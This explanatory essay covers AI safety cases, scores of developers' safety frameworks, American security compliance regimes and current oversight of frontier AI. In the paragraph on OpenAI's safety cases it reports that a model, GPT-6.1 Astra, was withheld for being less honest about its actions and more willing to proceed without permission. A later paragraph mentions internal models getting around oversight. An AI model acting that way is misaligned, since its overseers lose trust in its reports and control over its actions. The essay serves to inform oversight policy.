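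Dissent reports are useful only if their authors are willing to write unwelcome ones. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from speaking openly. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company replied that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but either way, future authors of dissent reports will know about the dismissals.

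OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines were a plan that OpenAI was still putting into practice when it published them. By November, it said that it had introduced safety cases and that every model needed a safety review before moving to the next stage. It had also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes act on bad results, which is the minimum a safety case requires.

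### What developers' safety frameworks promise

A safety case covers one system, while a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's general policy for all its advanced models. If a framework ties safeguards to a capability threshold, the company has to explain in the safety case why the threshold is set at the right level and why the safeguards are strong enough.

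*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and were grouped into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion the company did not mention to 100% for one it met to the highest standard. Vague promises, such as "we may consider", scored lower than firm ones.

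Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Most companies could improve a lot by copying promises others have already made, since a company that matched the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The results for deployment measures, meaning safeguards against misuse, are the most relevant to high-risk tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top score of 40%. OpenAI described well what its safeguards should achieve, including resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and limiting some functions to vetted users. But no company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None proved that its measures were sufficient for its own thresholds. Only OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, described a process for outsiders to verify those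 measures, and both kept it optional.

A company that doesn't set a numerical threshold in advance can always say it met its target. OpenAI published refusal rates for Astra, but its framework had not said what rate would be too low. OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them consider competitors' weaker safeguards when judging their own. If several companies used such clauses, they could all lower their standards without breaking a promise.

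The scores measure companies' documents rather than their safety, so a careful company that publishes little gets a low score, while a careless one can score well by writing an impressive policy. Stelling and colleagues accept both limits and acknowledge that scoring requires judgement, so they publish their reasons for each of the 780 individual scores. They work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and that framework came third. They assessed Anthropic's policy from May 2025, so Anthropic's score doesn't reflect the later version that dropped the pledge to pause.

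All 12 companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. An outside test is much less reassuring if the company can choose which findings the public sees.

### What seven American compliance regimes have in common

Other industries no longer rely on companies' word that their safeguards are good enough. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American regimes that require private organisations to meet security standards (one of their tables lists an eighth, for cloud services). The seven cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, defence contractors' systems, and companies that handle classified information.

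The researchers found that a regime needs four elements: an organisation with enough authority, staff and expertise to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Regimes with a weak element had more frequent security gaps. The rules for health records, for example, cover more than a million organisations, but at one point the government had only 60 investigators.

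Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company cannot run a nuclear power plant in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The company must report events that could compromise the plant's security, and the commission sends more inspectors where problems recur or could do the most harm. The commission can fine the company, publish its violations, or change, suspend or revoke its licence. Before imposing new rules, it asks for public comments and estimates the costs and benefits. The possibility of losing its licence gives a company a strong reason to fix problems early, even if the commission rarely revokes one.

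More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. The chemical programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, was more flexible. It applied only to sites that held specified quantities of dangerous chemicals. Each site had to meet 18 standards for results, such as deterring theft and securing computer systems, but could choose its own methods. A factory might build a fence, while a university could put better locks on one laboratory. Each site wrote a security plan, which government inspectors reviewed and helped improve.

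This looks a lot like a safety case, and it suits AI developers whose systems differ. But in 2020, government auditors found that officials had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, and the government could no longer enforce it. An AI regime would face much faster changes in attacks and defences, so it would need a duty to revise its standards often. It would also need a legal basis that doesn't lapse.

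The case studies also give good reason to distrust self-assessment. For years, American defence contractors could declare their own compliance with cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors checked a sample and found that contractors did not consistently use the required controls, and some had no multifactor login. Health organisations did no better when the government began to audit them. These organisations had fairly clear rules, so AI developers who assess themselves against vague ones will probably do worse.

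Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime produces the best security, because there is little public data. Their four elements therefore explain compliance better than they explain safety. A company can comply with every rule and still have its model stolen by an attacker who adapts.

### Four options for AI

From these regimes, Mitch and colleagues developed three possible regimes for AI security, plus a fourth option without binding standards.

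| Option | Who would have to comply | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards set by law, with government inspections and penetration tests | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Developers that want government customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
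| Self-regulation, with government help on standards, intelligence and testing | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Whether to set legal security standards depends mainly on how much harm people expect. If a stolen model could cause a catastrophe, the company that lost it would suffer only a small part of the harm, so it has too little reason to protect the model. This is a reason to set legal standards for a model like Astra. For an ordinary office assistant, the same standards would mostly keep small companies out of the market.

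Under the legal option, the amount of computing power used to train a model would determine whether the rules cover it. This measure is less reliable than the quantities used in the chemical programme, because a tonne of chlorine is always more dangerous than a kilogram, whereas a small model with good tools can be more dangerous than a larger one without them. Regulators could use computing power to decide which developers have to register, but they would also need to test what the models can do.

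Industry bodies can gain legal powers over time. American electricity companies began with voluntary standards, which some did not fully follow. Their industry group then asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005. AI companies may be starting down a similar path. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. The companies' staff know the technology better than any regulator does, but the companies would be writing their own rules.

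### Who checks now

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Commission can therefore assess both whether a framework is good enough and whether the company followed it.

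California's SB-53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) requires large developers to publish a framework. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what counts as a violation. The law could also discourage a company from setting the precise targets that outsiders need to judge its safeguards, because a company that promises less is less likely to be in violation.

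OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. It applies to OpenAI's released models, but only in some cases to those the company uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

Illinois's audit law could help outsiders find out whether a company keeps its promises, but how much an audit reveals depends on what the auditor examines. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a review could confirm that staff had written a report on the safeguards without showing that the safeguards worked.

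President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it belongs with the weakest of RAND's options. An auditor could still find problems if a company gave it full access and let it publish the results.

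OpenAI has also promised to place outside assessors inside the company, but on 9 October it was still finalising their contracts. Assessors who could watch a training run would learn much more than readers of a published framework, especially if they could also see the dissent reports and question the people who wrote them. They would need the right to publish their findings, since the company pays for their access and can end it.

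On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by the company, described a plan for rules requiring several developers to each show that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed an agreed level of ability. A developer that paused would fall less far behind, because its rivals would have to meet the same test. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.
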